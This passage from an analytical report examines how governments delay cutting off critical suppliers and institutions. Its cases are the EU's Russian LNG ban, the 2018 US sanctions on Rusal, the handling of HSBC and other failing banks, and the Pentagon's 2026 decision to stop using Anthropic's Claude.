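In early December 2026, the LNG ban was still due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Jørgensen said on 24 November that it would go ahead regardless of the outcome of peace talks between the United States and Russia, according to Euronews' *EU won't return to Russian energy regardless of US-led peace talks* (2026). A separate ban, also starting on 1 January, covers condensate, a light oil that Yamal LNG produces along with its gas, according to Gas Processing News' *Fresh EU sanctions set to hit condensate imports from Russia's Yamal LNG* (2026).

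Forbes Greece suggested in October that the energy crisis might make the EU miss the date for its gas ban. In November, EU negotiators agreed to postpone from 2027 to 2029 separate rules on reporting methane emissions from imported fuel. They cited energy-market pressures (The Brussels Times, *EU delays methane rules for fossil fuel imports, citing energy-market pressures*, 2026). The gas ban would be harder to postpone because changing a regulation takes a new vote and the emergency clause covers only a few weeks at a time.

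American sanctions might also have stopped the trade before the EU did. A law that President Donald Trump signed in September gave the president 30 days to review who met its criteria. One criterion describes the majority owner of Yamal LNG, which Humpert (2026), in *US sanctions could shake Europe's Russian LNG plans*, identifies as the Russian company Novatek. Humpert notes that lawyers disagreed about how much choice the president had. Either way, the president could waive the sanctions in the national interest. Russian LNG was still reaching European ports in late November.

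Levi expects buyers to import as much as they can until the last day. If the date holds, Russian LNG will stop entering the EU four years and ten months after the invasion. Pipeline gas can keep flowing to Hungary, Slovakia and Greece until the autumn of 2027. Greek tankers can carry Yamal's LNG to customers elsewhere until at least July.

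## American sanctions on the aluminium producer Rusal, 2018–2019

In April 2018, the United States cut off Rusal, the largest aluminium producer outside China, without warning the company's customers. It acted much faster than Europe, which took almost four years to pass a law against buying Russian gas. However, the United States began to undo its decision after seventeen days.

### The listing and the first licence

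On 6 April 2018 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on seven Russian oligarchs, twelve companies they owned or controlled, and 17 senior officials. One of the oligarchs was Oleg Deripaska, a billionaire close to the Kremlin. According to the Treasury's *Treasury Designates Russian Oligarchs, Officials, and Entities*, he had acted for a senior Russian official and worked in Russia's energy sector. The twelve companies included En+, a holding company Deripaska controlled, and Rusal, which En+ controlled and which made about 7% of the world's aluminium. Americans could no longer deal with either company. Foreigners who knowingly handled a significant transaction for them risked sanctions themselves, known as secondary sanctions.

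In *The United States Makes One Smart Move on Russia Sanctions*, Blanc (2018) describes a decision made under political pressure. In 2017 Congress had ordered Treasury to name rich Russians close to the government. The public list, released in January 2018, was partly copied from the *Forbes* ranking of billionaires, and after that embarrassment the administration had to show it was serious. Leaving out Deripaska would also have looked suspicious, because he had been a client of Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman.

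Treasury expected some disruption. On the same day, its sanctions office, OFAC, issued a general licence, a published permission to do things the sanctions would otherwise forbid. It gave companies until 5 June to wind down existing contracts (OFAC, *Publication of Ukraine-Related Web General License 12 and Subsequent Iterations*, 2021). A second licence gave investors until 7 May to sell their Rusal shares and debt.

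The first licence gave customers two months to go on taking Rusal's metal, but they had to pay into a blocked American account that Rusal couldn't use. Earlier licences had set no such condition, according to the legal news site JD Supra. Without access to the money, Rusal had little reason to ship metal and stopped supplying customers almost immediately, so the licence gave them practically no extra time.

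### How the harm spread

Banks and traders also moved faster than the law required. The London Metal Exchange (LME), which sets the benchmark price, announced that it would stop accepting new Rusal metal from 17 April. According to Business Recorder's *Rusal-linked supply fears fuel aluminium's rise to six-year highs*, holders of Rusal metal feared secondary sanctions and preferred to deliver it to the exchange's warehouses before that date. Stocks there rose by 94,450 tonnes, or 7.5%, yet the price also rose. Aluminium was still available, but buyers were afraid to own much of it.

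The price of aluminium was about $1,987 a tonne before the listing. A week later it had reached $2,340, after the largest weekly rise since the contract began in 1987 (Home, *Rusal sanctions shockwaves slam into aluminium market*, 2018). On 19 April it touched $2,718 (Bloomberg News, *Aluminum, nickel burst higher as U.S. sanctions upend metals*, 2018), a rise of 37% in under two weeks. Some of the rise came from investment funds that had bet on a fall and had to buy when the news broke, so the peak probably overstated the shortage.

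The more serious trouble was in alumina, the powder that smelters turn into aluminium. Rusal sold only about 6% of the world's alumina, but its refinery at Aughinish in Ireland supplied Europe's largest smelter, run by the mining company Rio Tinto at Dunkirk. Rusal suspended those deliveries and also stopped supplying the German firm Trimet, which had a smelter in the French Alps and three plants in Germany. Alumina prices more than doubled. The market was already tight because the world's largest refinery, in Brazil, had halved its output after environmental complaints.

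Other suppliers couldn't fill the gap, Blanc explains, because the only big producers with spare capacity were Chinese, and their prices had historically been too high for export. Carmakers and aircraft makers also certify the metal they use, which obliges smelters to certify their alumina, so changing supplier takes at least a year. Rusal's share of world supply, about 6%, therefore understated how much its customers depended on it. A customer who needed certified alumina within a month couldn't use alumina from other producers if none of it had passed the tests.

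### Who asked for relief

Reuters' *How a Russian aluminum giant escaped the noose of US sanctions* (2018) draws on more than a dozen officials and industry sources, who said that France, Germany, Ireland and Italy had lobbied Washington. Irish officials met managers of the Aughinish plant on 13 April, heard that it might close, and complained to the Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin. The French finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, telephoned Mnuchin and raised the matter again in person the following week. Senator Johnny Isakson told the Senate that the Swedes had also called to complain, saying "You all are killing us."

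Rio Tinto went to the French government and to OFAC, while Trimet asked the German government to intervene. In the United States, Boeing and several carmakers raised concerns. The Aluminum Association, a trade body, showed the administration that Russian aluminium had met 12% of American demand the year before. Carmakers also worried about palladium, which they need for catalytic converters, because Rusal supplied soda to Norilsk Nickel, the world's biggest palladium producer.

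### Six extensions and a deal

On 23 April Treasury issued a new licence for Rusal alone. It moved the deadline to 23 October and dropped the rule about blocked accounts for new payments. Treasury also promised not to punish foreigners for doing what the licence allowed Americans to do. In a statement reprinted in Crowell & Moring's *RUSAL Receives Extended General License from OFAC* (2018), Mnuchin said that "given the impact on our partners and allies", companies would have more time while Treasury considered Rusal's petition to come off the list. The price of aluminium fell by as much as 10% on the news.

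Treasury extended the deadline five more times. The dates below come from OFAC's *Publication of Ukraine-Related Web General License 14 and Subsequent Iterations* (2021) and from the first licence.

| Date of licence | New deadline | Days a customer could count on |
|---|---|---|
| 6 April 2018 | 5 June 2018 | 60 |
| 23 April 2018 | 23 October 2018 | 183 |
| 21 September 2018 | 12 November 2018 | 52 |
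| 12 October 2018 | 12 December 2018 | 61 |
| 9 November 2018 | 7 January 2019 | 59 |
| 7 December 2018 | 21 January 2019 | 45 |
| 16 January 2019 | 28 January 2019 | 12 |

Together the licences covered almost ten months, close to the year a manufacturer needs to change supplier. But customers could not plan on having ten months, because Treasury granted the time in stages. Treasury had also said that it might lift the sanctions altogether, which gave buyers even less reason to pay for testing another firm's metal. The delay therefore did little to reduce dependence on Rusal, but it gave Treasury time to negotiate. Blanc thinks the September extension was clever, because it moved the deadline from just before the American midterm elections to just after them, when the administration would be under less pressure to accept a poor deal.

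On 19 December the U.S. Treasury (2018) told Congress that it had reached an agreement and would lift the sanctions in 30 days. Deripaska's stake in En+ would fall from about 70% to 44.95%. Part of the difference would go to the Russian state bank VTB, which held the shares as security for loans, and part to a charitable foundation. The Swiss trading company Glencore would swap its Rusal shares for shares in En+, which would dilute Deripaska's stake further. Deripaska could vote no more than 35% of the En+ shares and nominate no more than four of its twelve directors. He would receive no cash from the transactions. En+ and Rusal had to certify every month that they were keeping to the terms. Treasury took both companies off the list on 27 January 2019 and left Deripaska on it.

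### Success or retreat

Treasury presented this as a success in its letter, saying the sanctions had achieved their aims of reducing Deripaska's ownership of the companies and ending his control over them. Senator Mike Crapo defended the agreement in the Congressional Record's *Disapproving the President's Proposal to Take an Action* (2019), comparing it to a deferred prosecution agreement, in which a prosecutor holds back charges as long as a company keeps its promises. He also warned that Vladimir Putin might nationalise Rusal if it stayed on the list. GlobalCapital's *Rusal sanctions are still working, even as they go* likewise rejected some investors' view that the listing had been a mistake.

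Other observers thought the United States had simply backed down. In April a Reuters columnist wrote that the damage had shocked Washington into backtracking. The German Marshall Fund's *Deripaska, EN+, and Rusal* concluded that OFAC can sanction the world's richest people but has to avoid collateral economic damage. Blanc went furthest and called the sanctions a strategic failure, because they were supposed to make Russian insiders press Putin to change course. Blanc argued that Treasury could have targeted Deripaska's shareholding alone if the goal had been to reduce his stake, so the sale of shares was a way to save face.

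Critics in Congress mostly complained that Deripaska had given up too little. Representative Jim Himes, in the Congressional Record's *Disapproval of President's Proposal Relating to Application of Certain Sanctions* (2019), argued that 35% of the votes can be enough to control a company, and that people and firms linked to Deripaska would hold another 28% of the shares. Treasury answered that independent trustees would vote those shares, but Himes had asked three times who the trustees were and got no reply. Senator Robert Menendez objected that handing shares to VTB would pay off a large debt Deripaska owed. Representative Adam Schiff said the Kremlin's behaviour had not changed.

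A 2017 law gave Congress 30 days to block the delisting. On 16 January, a motion to bring the block to a final vote in the Senate failed 57–42, three votes short of the 60 it needed. Eleven Republicans joined the Democrats in supporting the motion, according to Reuters' *Senate Backs End to Sanctions on Firms Tied to Deripaska* (2019). The House voted 362–53 the next day to keep the sanctions, with 136 Republicans in favour, but CNN (2019) called this a symbolic rebuke, since the Senate vote had already settled the matter.

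The order of events supports the view that Treasury retreated. It granted relief on 23 April, before Deripaska had given up any shares, and Mnuchin named the harm to allies as the reason. In its notice of 6 April, Treasury had written at length about Ukraine, Syria and cyberattacks but hadn't mentioned wanting Deripaska to sell. Still, after seeing what a listing could do to it, Rusal accepted American scrutiny of its board that it would never have offered otherwise. The sanctions changed how two companies were run, which was much less than Treasury had set out to achieve.

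### Learning the cost by acting

Treasury decided quickly because it didn't know how much disruption the decision would cause. Blanc points out that Rusal's share of its market was roughly comparable to Iran's share of the oil market, and Washington had accepted some disruption when it put sanctions on Iranian oil. Treasury understood banks and oil, but it learned how the aluminium industry worked only after disrupting it. The first licence set the execution delay at 60 days, and each extension lengthened it. Customers never had to stop buying, because Treasury lifted the sanctions a day before the last deadline. For Russian gas, most of the delay came before the binding decision, because Europe's dependence on the pipelines was obvious to everyone there.

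Treasury could have found out much of this by asking. European governments had helped to plan earlier sanctions on Russia, but this time they had no chance to comment. The State Department's sanctions coordinator, Daniel Fried, had retired in 2017, and a hiring freeze had kept the post empty. But asking might have alerted Deripaska, who could then have moved assets out of reach. Companies that depend on a supplier also have a motive to exaggerate the harm of losing it, as German industry may have done over gas.

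David Mortlock, who designed earlier American sanctions on Russia, defended learning by trial, telling Reuters that sanctions aren't a precise science and that OFAC can adjust them if the impact is larger than it wants. A hypothetical example shows when this makes sense. Suppose a cut-off would prevent harm of 300, and its cost is equally likely to be 50 or 800. If the government couldn't reverse the cut-off, it should do nothing, because the average cost of 425 exceeds the harm prevented. If it can try the cut-off for two weeks at an extra cost of 20, and then continue only if the true cost is 50, it gains 105 on average. A survey of the industry that gave the same answer at a cost of 1 would be better, with an average gain of 124.

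The trial also does harm that this calculation leaves out, because the target and others like it see the government give way. A War on the Rocks discussion of Agathe Demarais's book *Backfire* says that Washington lost credibility by changing course. The next company of Rusal's size could reasonably expect sanctions against it to be lifted if its customers complained loudly enough.

FPRI's *Anatomy of a Muddle* (2019) proposes announcing such sanctions in advance, with a grace period long enough for customers to find other supplies. That would probably have spared Dunkirk and Aughinish, but it would also have given Rusal time to prepare. Within two weeks of the listing, its officials were meeting Chinese companies to discuss selling metal in China and buying alumina. With a year's notice, Rusal might have moved much of its trade to China, leaving Treasury with less to bargain with.

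### Later measures on Russian aluminium

When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States, Britain and the European Union left Rusal itself off their sanctions lists, and restricted its metal later and in stages. In 2023 the United States put a 200% tariff on Russian aluminium, which nearly closed the American market to it without threatening buyers elsewhere. According to Fastmarkets' *Aluminium, nickel avoid direct sanctions*, direct American sanctions would change little in the US physical market after this tariff.

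In April 2024 the United States and Britain banned imports of newly produced Russian aluminium and stopped the exchanges in London and Chicago from accepting it. Metal made before 13 April stayed tradable, so holders had no reason to dump it as they had in 2018. Foreign manufacturers could still buy directly from Rusal. The EU banned imports of Russian primary aluminium in February 2025, but it let importers bring in 275,000 tonnes over the following year while they looked for other suppliers.

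Each of these designs avoids something that went wrong in 2018. Janet Yellen, the Treasury secretary in 2024, said the aim was to cut Russia's earnings while protecting allies from spillovers, the same harm that had forced Mnuchin to ease the sanctions on Rusal. This doesn't prove that officials were applying the lesson of Rusal, because American buyers had already turned away from Russian metal, so a tariff would do them little harm, and a bloc of 27 governments tends to act in stages anyway. Companies also lobbied on both sides this time. Some aluminium producers wanted tougher European sanctions on a competitor, while Rusal argued that it gave customers a stable supply of low-carbon metal.

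The later measures have lasted longer than the 2018 listing but took much longer to introduce. The EU decided on its ban three years after the invasion, and the transition was not due to end until February 2026. Two months later, according to S&P Global's *World Bank's 21.6% aluminum price growth forecast is being eclipsed* (2026), non-Russian aluminium was in short supply, and prices were above a World Bank forecast that already put the year's average at $3,200 a tonne.

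## Large banks that were not prosecuted or closed on time

Gazprom and Rusal sold goods from abroad, whereas a large bank often works inside the economy of the authorities that police it. It holds people's savings, passes on their wages and lends to other banks, so closing it abruptly would hurt millions of innocent customers. Prosecutors have been slow to seek criminal convictions of large banks, and supervisors have often let failing ones stay open.

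### HSBC and the threat to its charter

In December 2012 HSBC, a British bank and one of the world's largest, admitted breaking American laws on money laundering and sanctions. The U.S. Department of Justice's *HSBC Holdings Plc. and HSBC Bank USA N.A. Admit to Anti-Money Laundering* reports that from 2006 to 2009 HSBC's American bank put Mexico in its lowest category of money-laundering risk and failed to monitor more than $670 billion of wire transfers from HSBC's Mexican bank. Drug traffickers, including the Sinaloa cartel, laundered at least $881 million through the American bank. HSBC companies in other countries deleted the names of sanctioned countries from payment messages, which helped about $660 million of forbidden payments pass through American banks.

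HSBC paid about $1.92 billion and signed a five-year deferred prosecution agreement. Prosecutors filed four felony charges but agreed not to pursue them while the bank improved its controls under an outside monitor. The bank never pleaded guilty, and the charges lapsed in December 2017.

The House Financial Services Committee's *Too Big to Jail* (2016) tries to work out why the Justice Department settled. Republican staff wrote it and the full committee never adopted it, though Gulf News' *Some banks are too big even for US Justice Department* notes that no other member published a dissent. The staff worked from Treasury emails because the Justice Department gave them no records.

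The emails show that on 4 September 2012 the head of the department's money-laundering section told other agencies on a call that it was considering asking HSBC for a guilty plea. This surprised the officials on the call from the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's bank regulator. Six days later George Osborne, the British finance minister, wrote to the chairman of the Federal Reserve and copied in the Treasury secretary. Osborne warned that prosecuting such an important bank could spread panic to other banks and threaten economic stability, particularly in Europe and Asia.

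The agencies spoke again on 11 September. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which licenses national banks in the United States, said that after a guilty plea it would have to decide whether to hold a hearing on revoking HSBC's American charter. The FSA called HSBC the second most systemically important bank in the world and said that even the threat of losing the charter could cause a global financial disaster. It wanted every agency to have a contingency plan before any prosecution, though it didn't argue against prosecution itself. On 7 November the attorney general, Eric Holder, joined a meeting where the department offered HSBC's executives the deferred agreement.

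The emails show that the specialists recommended a plea and that their superiors wanted to know how a plea would affect the financial system. The emails don't give Holder's reasons, so the staff inferred them from the order of events. The inference is probably right. Lack of evidence can't have been the obstacle, since the bank was ready to confess. Holder also came close to saying so in March 2013, telling the Senate that some banks had grown so large that "it does become difficult for us to prosecute them". After an outcry, Holder told a House committee in May that these words had been misconstrued, that banks were "not too big to jail", and that the department would bring any case it could prove.

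American prosecutors had reason to worry that indicting a large bank could destroy it. In 2002 they indicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which had about 28,000 employees in the United States. Its clients left, and the firm collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the employees' jobs.

Nobody at the Justice Department seems to have had a good estimate of how much a criminal case against HSBC would harm the financial system. The department asked the Treasury, which replied that it couldn't offer a meaningful assessment. The British made the most confident forecasts, but they had a large bank to protect. German ministers had also relied on an interested party, BASF, for warnings about gas, but they had economists' published estimates as well.

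The economy's dependence on HSBC doesn't explain why prosecutors charged none of its employees, because putting a compliance officer on trial would not have put deposits at risk. The Justice Department may have found no case it expected to win, since proving that a particular person meant to break the law is harder than proving that a bank had poor controls.

By September 2012 the authorities had no doubt that HSBC had broken the law, so the recognition delay was over. They still had to decide whether a conviction would prevent enough harm to justify the risk. The deferred agreement made a conviction look less worthwhile, because it promised better controls with almost no harm to HSBC's customers. It also left HSBC some room to bargain. Holder had presented the terms as final and wanted the deal public within a week, but the talks lasted another month. Under the first draft, an executive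 with a failing compliance score would automatically lose the whole year's bonus, but the final version made that penalty optional.

A regulator with less at stake acted faster. In August 2012 New York State's financial regulator threatened to revoke the licence of Standard Chartered, another British bank, and settled with it within days, while federal agencies were still investigating. The federal agencies then hurried to settle with HSBC before New York could act first again. OFAC accepted the settlement figure before it had examined all the suspect payments. Rivalry between agencies shortened the delay but did not make the settlement tougher.

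### Guilty pleas that left the banks open

Large banks did plead guilty soon afterwards. Before each of the two pleas in 2014, prosecutors asked regulators whether they would take away the bank's licence, and went ahead once they had reason to think the regulators wouldn't.

| Bank | Plea | Offence | Paid | What happened to the business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Suisse | May 2014 | Helping Americans evade tax | $2.6 billion | Kept its New York licence, with a monitor |
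| BNP Paribas | mid-2014 | Moving money for Sudan, Iran and Cuba | $8.9 billion | Kept its licence but lost direct dollar clearing in some business lines for a year |
| TD Bank | October 2024 | Conspiracy to launder money and weak controls | $3.1 billion | Kept its charter, with its American assets capped at $434 billion |

BNP Paribas was nearly as large as HSBC, and its guilty plea caused no panic. Critics of the HSBC settlement can fairly cite this as evidence that prosecutors had been too timid. But the FSA had warned mainly about HSBC losing its charter, and that warning is untested because regulators let all three banks keep their licences.

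Many of the worst effects of a conviction come from laws other than the one the bank broke. A convicted bank can face ten years of heavy restrictions on managing American pension money, and securities law bars it from some kinds of fund business. The agencies in charge can waive these penalties, and they did for Credit Suisse. With the waivers, the bank paid its fine and acquired a criminal record, but its customers barely noticed.

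Prosecutors can also choose a charge that does not automatically put a bank's charter under review. A conviction for money laundering itself obliges the OCC to start proceedings over the charter. TD pleaded guilty to conspiracy instead, and Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that this had spared the bank a hearing on its charter.

A plea with waivers therefore punishes a bank without cutting it off. Because the bank can still do everything it did before, the plea's effect depends on whether the bank cares enough about money and reputation to change. Credit Suisse is a discouraging example. In May 2025 one of its companies pleaded guilty to helping Americans hide more than $4 billion, and admitted that this broke Credit Suisse's 2014 agreement. A fine would restrain an actor even less if it wanted something other than profit.

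The limits imposed on BNP Paribas and TD went further. BNP's ban covered only direct clearing and began in January 2015, six months after the plea, so the bank could route payments through other banks and had time to arrange it. TD's cap lets existing customers stay but stops the bank from growing in the United States. The Federal Reserve also capped the growth of Wells Fargo, a large American bank, from 2018 to 2025. While regulators wait for a bank to reform, a cap stops it from becoming more harmful to close, though it doesn't make the bank any easier to close.

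### Failing banks that governments leave open

A bank is insolvent when its assets are worth less than it owes. Unlike most firms, an insolvent bank can operate for years by using new deposits to pay off old ones, until a regulator closes it. *Forbearance* is a regulator's choice not to use a power against a firm that meets the conditions for using it.

Brown and Dinç (2011), in *Too Many to Fail*, asked whether governments are more reluctant to close or take over a failing bank when the rest of the banking system is weak. They followed the ten largest banks in each of 21 emerging economies from 1994 to 2000. Of the 164 private banks, governments took over or closed 40, and other institutions bought 32. Governments continued to run 34 of the 40 themselves.

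The study estimates a hazard rate, the rate at which banks leave the sample at a given moment among those that have survived until then. A weak bank can leave in two ways, because another bank may buy it before the government acts, so the model has a separate rate for each kind of exit *j*:

*λ*ⱼ(*t*) = *b*ⱼ(*t*) × exp(*β*ⱼ*X* + *μ*ⱼ)

*b*ⱼ(*t*) is a baseline rate that changes over time, and *X* contains facts about the bank and its country, including the bank's own capital and income. The coefficients *β*ⱼ measure how much each fact affects the rate. The term *μ*ⱼ represents factors missing from the data, which can make the same bank unusually likely both to attract a buyer and to draw government intervention.

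Brown and Dinç found that the rate at which governments take over or close banks rises by about 15–40% when the average capital ratio of the *other* banks in the country rises from the 25th percentile to the 75th. That ratio shouldn't matter if governments considered only the bank in question. For example, suppose a bank is so troubled that the government of a country with a weak banking system would close such banks at a rate of 0.5 a year, which means an average wait of two years. In a healthy system, the rate would be 0.575 to 0.7 a year, and the average wait would be three to seven months shorter.

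A bad economy doesn't explain the result, since it should lead to more closures, and the effect remains after controlling for growth, inflation and banking crises. The effect is stronger for large banks and for weak ones. It is weaker in countries with a budget surplus or a small deficit, which suggests that governments delay partly because they can't afford the clean-up. A better reason for delay would be that closing one bank could bring down others that had lent to it, but the study found no evidence of this. Its test was crude, because it used yearly accounts to measure loans that often last one night.

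The study counts only takeovers and closures, so a government that quietly lent to a bank or restricted its business would appear to have done nothing. Some of the delay may also have been sensible. When every bank is weak, a failed one has few healthy buyers, and more may appear later. But leaving an insolvent bank open is risky, because its owners have nothing left to lose and may gamble with the depositors' money.

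Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, studied forbearance in the United States using confidential records of more than 200,000 bank examinations between 2000 and 2023. Many smaller banks alternate between federal and state examiners, and federal examiners give lower ratings to banks in the same condition. This created a kind of natural experiment, because some banks happened to get the stricter federal examiners early in the financial crisis of 2007–2009. These banks were 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail during the crisis, compared with an overall failure rate of 3.4%, and those that failed closed about a year sooner.

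Faster closure lowered the federal deposit insurer's losses on these banks, relative to their assets, by about 9%. Stricter supervision also reduced lending, including loans to businesses, during a recession, so some temporary forbearance can be worth the larger insurance losses. The banks studied were state-chartered and had less than $10 billion of assets. Supervisors presumably have more reason to hesitate over a large bank, but the experiment can't measure how much more.

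### Whether supervisors see the losses

Supervisors may leave a failing bank open because they do not know it is failing, or they may know and keep quiet. Martynova, Perotti and Suarez (2022) list motives for keeping quiet that earlier research proposed. Supervisors may want to hide their own past mistakes or avoid starting a panic, and politicians may worry about the budget or the next election.

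Confidential ratings help to separate the two explanations because they record what supervisors thought before anyone outside knew. They show that American supervisors nearly always knew a bank was in trouble in the year before it failed. Examiners grade each bank from 1, the best, to 5. Correia and colleagues report that 70% of the grades in that last year were 5 and only 7% were 1 or 2. Examiners visited these banks every 177 days on average, compared with every 415 days for all banks.

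Over the five years before failure, though, 52% of the grades were still 1 or 2. Many of those banks may have been sound at the time. But simple ratios from the banks' own accounts are better than the confidential grades at predicting failure further in advance. *Failing Banks* (2025), by the same three economists, found that such ratios made American bank failures highly predictable from 1863 to 2024. Supervisors had these accounts, so they either missed the warning or didn't let it affect the grade.

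The grades can't show whether supervisors failed to see a bank's trouble or saw it and didn't declare it. A low grade leads to more examinations and often to formal orders, so an examiner who wants to give a bank time has a reason to grade it generously. The bank's accounts don't settle the question either. Banks have a lot of discretion over when to admit that a loan has gone bad, and examiners make them admit it. In the year before failure, a bank has a 30% chance of revising its reported capital downwards in the quarter after an examination, and a 2% chance of revising it upwards. The revised version of Correia and colleagues' paper describes closure as based on hard information that supervision partly produces. A supervisor who doesn't press a bank to write down its loans can truthfully say that its accounts show no insolvency.

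In earlier work with the same data, Brown and Dinç found that governments were less likely to take over or close failing banks shortly before elections. Not knowing that the banks were failing wouldn't explain this timing, so at least some of those governments knew and waited. Their newer finding, that governments are also less likely to act when many banks are weak, is more ambiguous. Supervisors may be too busy to examine so many weak banks, and a shortage of examiners would produce the same pattern as reluctance to act. Staff records could distinguish these explanations. If examiners had visited a bank and drafted a bad report that their superiors held back, the delay was deliberate.

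In 2017 the Swiss regulator, FINMA, gave Credit Suisse relief from capital requirements, which officials called a regulatory filter. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2024 that the filter was lawful but inappropriate. According to Bloomberg, it had obscured the bank's true state and prevented timely correction. *Swiss report fingers Finma on Credit Suisse capital ratio* reports that without the filter, the bank would have fallen below its minimum capital in 2022. FINMA could have calculated the lower figure because it had granted the filter, but the bank never formally breached the minimum, which would have forced FINMA to respond.

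FINMA (2024) accepted the criticism of how it had applied the filter, and welcomed the inquiry's call to give it more powers. A lack of power could explain what happened, as an alternative to a failure to see the problems or a reluctance to act. The Swiss Parliament (2024) blamed the bank's own leaders, who had defied numerous interventions by FINMA in the preceding years, and found that no misconduct by the authorities had caused the crisis. FINMA evidently saw much of the trouble but could not, or did not, make the bank change.

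### Closing a bank without stopping payments

After 2008, governments tried to make large banks easier to close. In 2011 the G20 group of large economies endorsed a standard for *resolution*, which means taking over a failing bank and making its investors bear the losses while its essential services continue. The largest banks have to plan for this and issue bonds that can absorb losses.

In a simplified example, a bank has assets of 100, funded by deposits of 80, special bonds of 12 and shareholders' equity of 8, and then loses 10. On Friday evening the authority takes control and cancels the shares, which covers 8 of the loss. The bondholders lose the other 2, and the authority converts their remaining 10 of bonds into new shares, a step known as a *bail-in*. On Monday the bank reopens with assets of 90, deposits of 80 and equity of 10. Its owners and managers are gone, but its customers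 can still make payments, much as users of an AI service could keep working if an older model replaced one that had been switched off.

The bank also needs cash, because frightened customers may withdraw their money even from a bank with plenty of capital. A plan therefore depends on a central bank willing to lend a lot at short notice.

The first large test came on 9 March 2023, when customers withdrew more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian bank with assets of $209 billion. They were set to withdraw another $100 billion on the morning of 10 March, and regulators closed the bank that day. Its supervisors had graded it 2, or satisfactory, so depositors recognised the danger before the supervisors did. Signature Bank in New York failed on 12 March, and First Republic in San Francisco failed on 1 May.

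The Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) shows that plans played a small part in these closures. The board coordinates national regulators and wrote the resolution standard. SVB had filed its first plan only three months before it failed, and regulators were still reviewing it. Signature had none, because its first was due that June. None of the three banks had the special bonds. On Friday the federal deposit insurer said that SVB customers would get part of their uninsured deposits within a week and a claim for the rest. On Sunday the government decided to protect all deposits at SVB and Signature, because it feared runs on similar banks. The insurer estimated that this decision would cost $15.8 billion, which other banks would have to pay.

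Shareholders lost everything, though, and the insurer had well-rehearsed procedures for running a failed bank until it found a buyer. It sold most of Signature's business in one week and SVB's in two. The Bank of England had planned to put SVB's small British subsidiary into insolvency, but it changed course over the weekend and sold the subsidiary to HSBC for £1.

The plan for Credit Suisse was far better, but the Swiss government chose not to use it. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had prepared with foreign regulators since the summer of 2022, had valued the bank twice and had the legal orders nearly ready. On Sunday 19 March 2023, it could have cancelled the bank's shares and converted more than 50 billion francs of its bonds. Credit Suisse would have reopened on Monday with capital equal to about 44% of its risk-weighted assets, several times the usual level. Instead, the government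 arranged for UBS, a rival bank, to buy Credit Suisse.

The purchase needed an emergency decree that took away the shareholders' right to vote on it. The state guaranteed up to 9 billion francs of UBS's possible losses, and the central bank offered up to 200 billion francs in new loans. Credit Suisse's shareholders received UBS shares worth 3 billion francs, while holders of one type of Credit Suisse bond lost about 16 billion, although shareholders usually bear losses before bondholders do. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that writing off those bonds had been unlawful, and FINMA appealed.

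Swiss officials feared that a bail-in so soon after the American failures would frighten markets around the world, and they doubted that customers would trust Credit Suisse even with new capital. Most of the 13 large investors interviewed by the Financial Stability Board were less worried. They had expected the bondholders to take losses and thought Credit Suisse's troubles were specific to the bank. A Swiss expert group heard much the same from foreign authorities and private institutions. The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, replies that the parliamentary inquiry confirmed that the takeover was better than the alternatives.

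The board concluded that its standard was sound because the Swiss had a workable alternative. It was judging its own work, but FINMA said it would have carried out the plan that Sunday if UBS had not agreed. The plan gave the government a fallback in the negotiations, but it didn't remove the reluctance to be the first to try a bail-in on a global bank. A plan that officials use only when no buyer appears will probably stay untested for a long time. UBS is now Switzerland's only global bank, so if it fails, there will be no larger Swiss bank to buy it.

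## The Pentagon's removal of Claude, February to October 2026

When the American military decided in February 2026 to stop using Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, it had no other such model running on its classified networks. It had no arrangement comparable to bank resolution, in which a bank keeps making payments while the authorities replace its owners. The military reached its decision in a few days and took about seven months to carry it out.

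### The dispute over two limits

Judge Rita Lin set out the history of the dispute in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it for top-secret projects. In July 2025 they signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms always prohibited the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and couldn't see what military users asked Claude to do.

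In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

According to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026), the Pentagon held that once the military buys a tool, its own rules govern how the tool is used. Officials added that the law already forbade the uses that worried Anthropic. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the military to call them in real time whenever it needed an exception. If they did propose that, an officer planning an operation would understandably refuse. Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to control lethal weapons, and that Congress had written surveillance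 law before AI could piece together so much information about people. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Both sides knew that switching from Claude would be hard. An official conceded in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that the military would struggle to replace it quickly because rival companies "are just behind" in specialised government work.

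On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the Pentagon's terms. If the company refused, he would declare it a risk to the military's supply chain, or he might make it provide Claude without the limits by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The threats implied both that Anthropic was too dangerous to deal with and that its product was too valuable to lose. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

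### Orders, letters and memos

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months. He threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it didn't help during that time. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, but said the company would continue to serve the Pentagon for up to six months.

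Civilian agencies moved fast. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for the rest of the government, suspended Claude that day, and the federal personnel office blocked access to it. The Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. On 2 March the health department was still asking employees to identify what depended on Claude and what might replace it.

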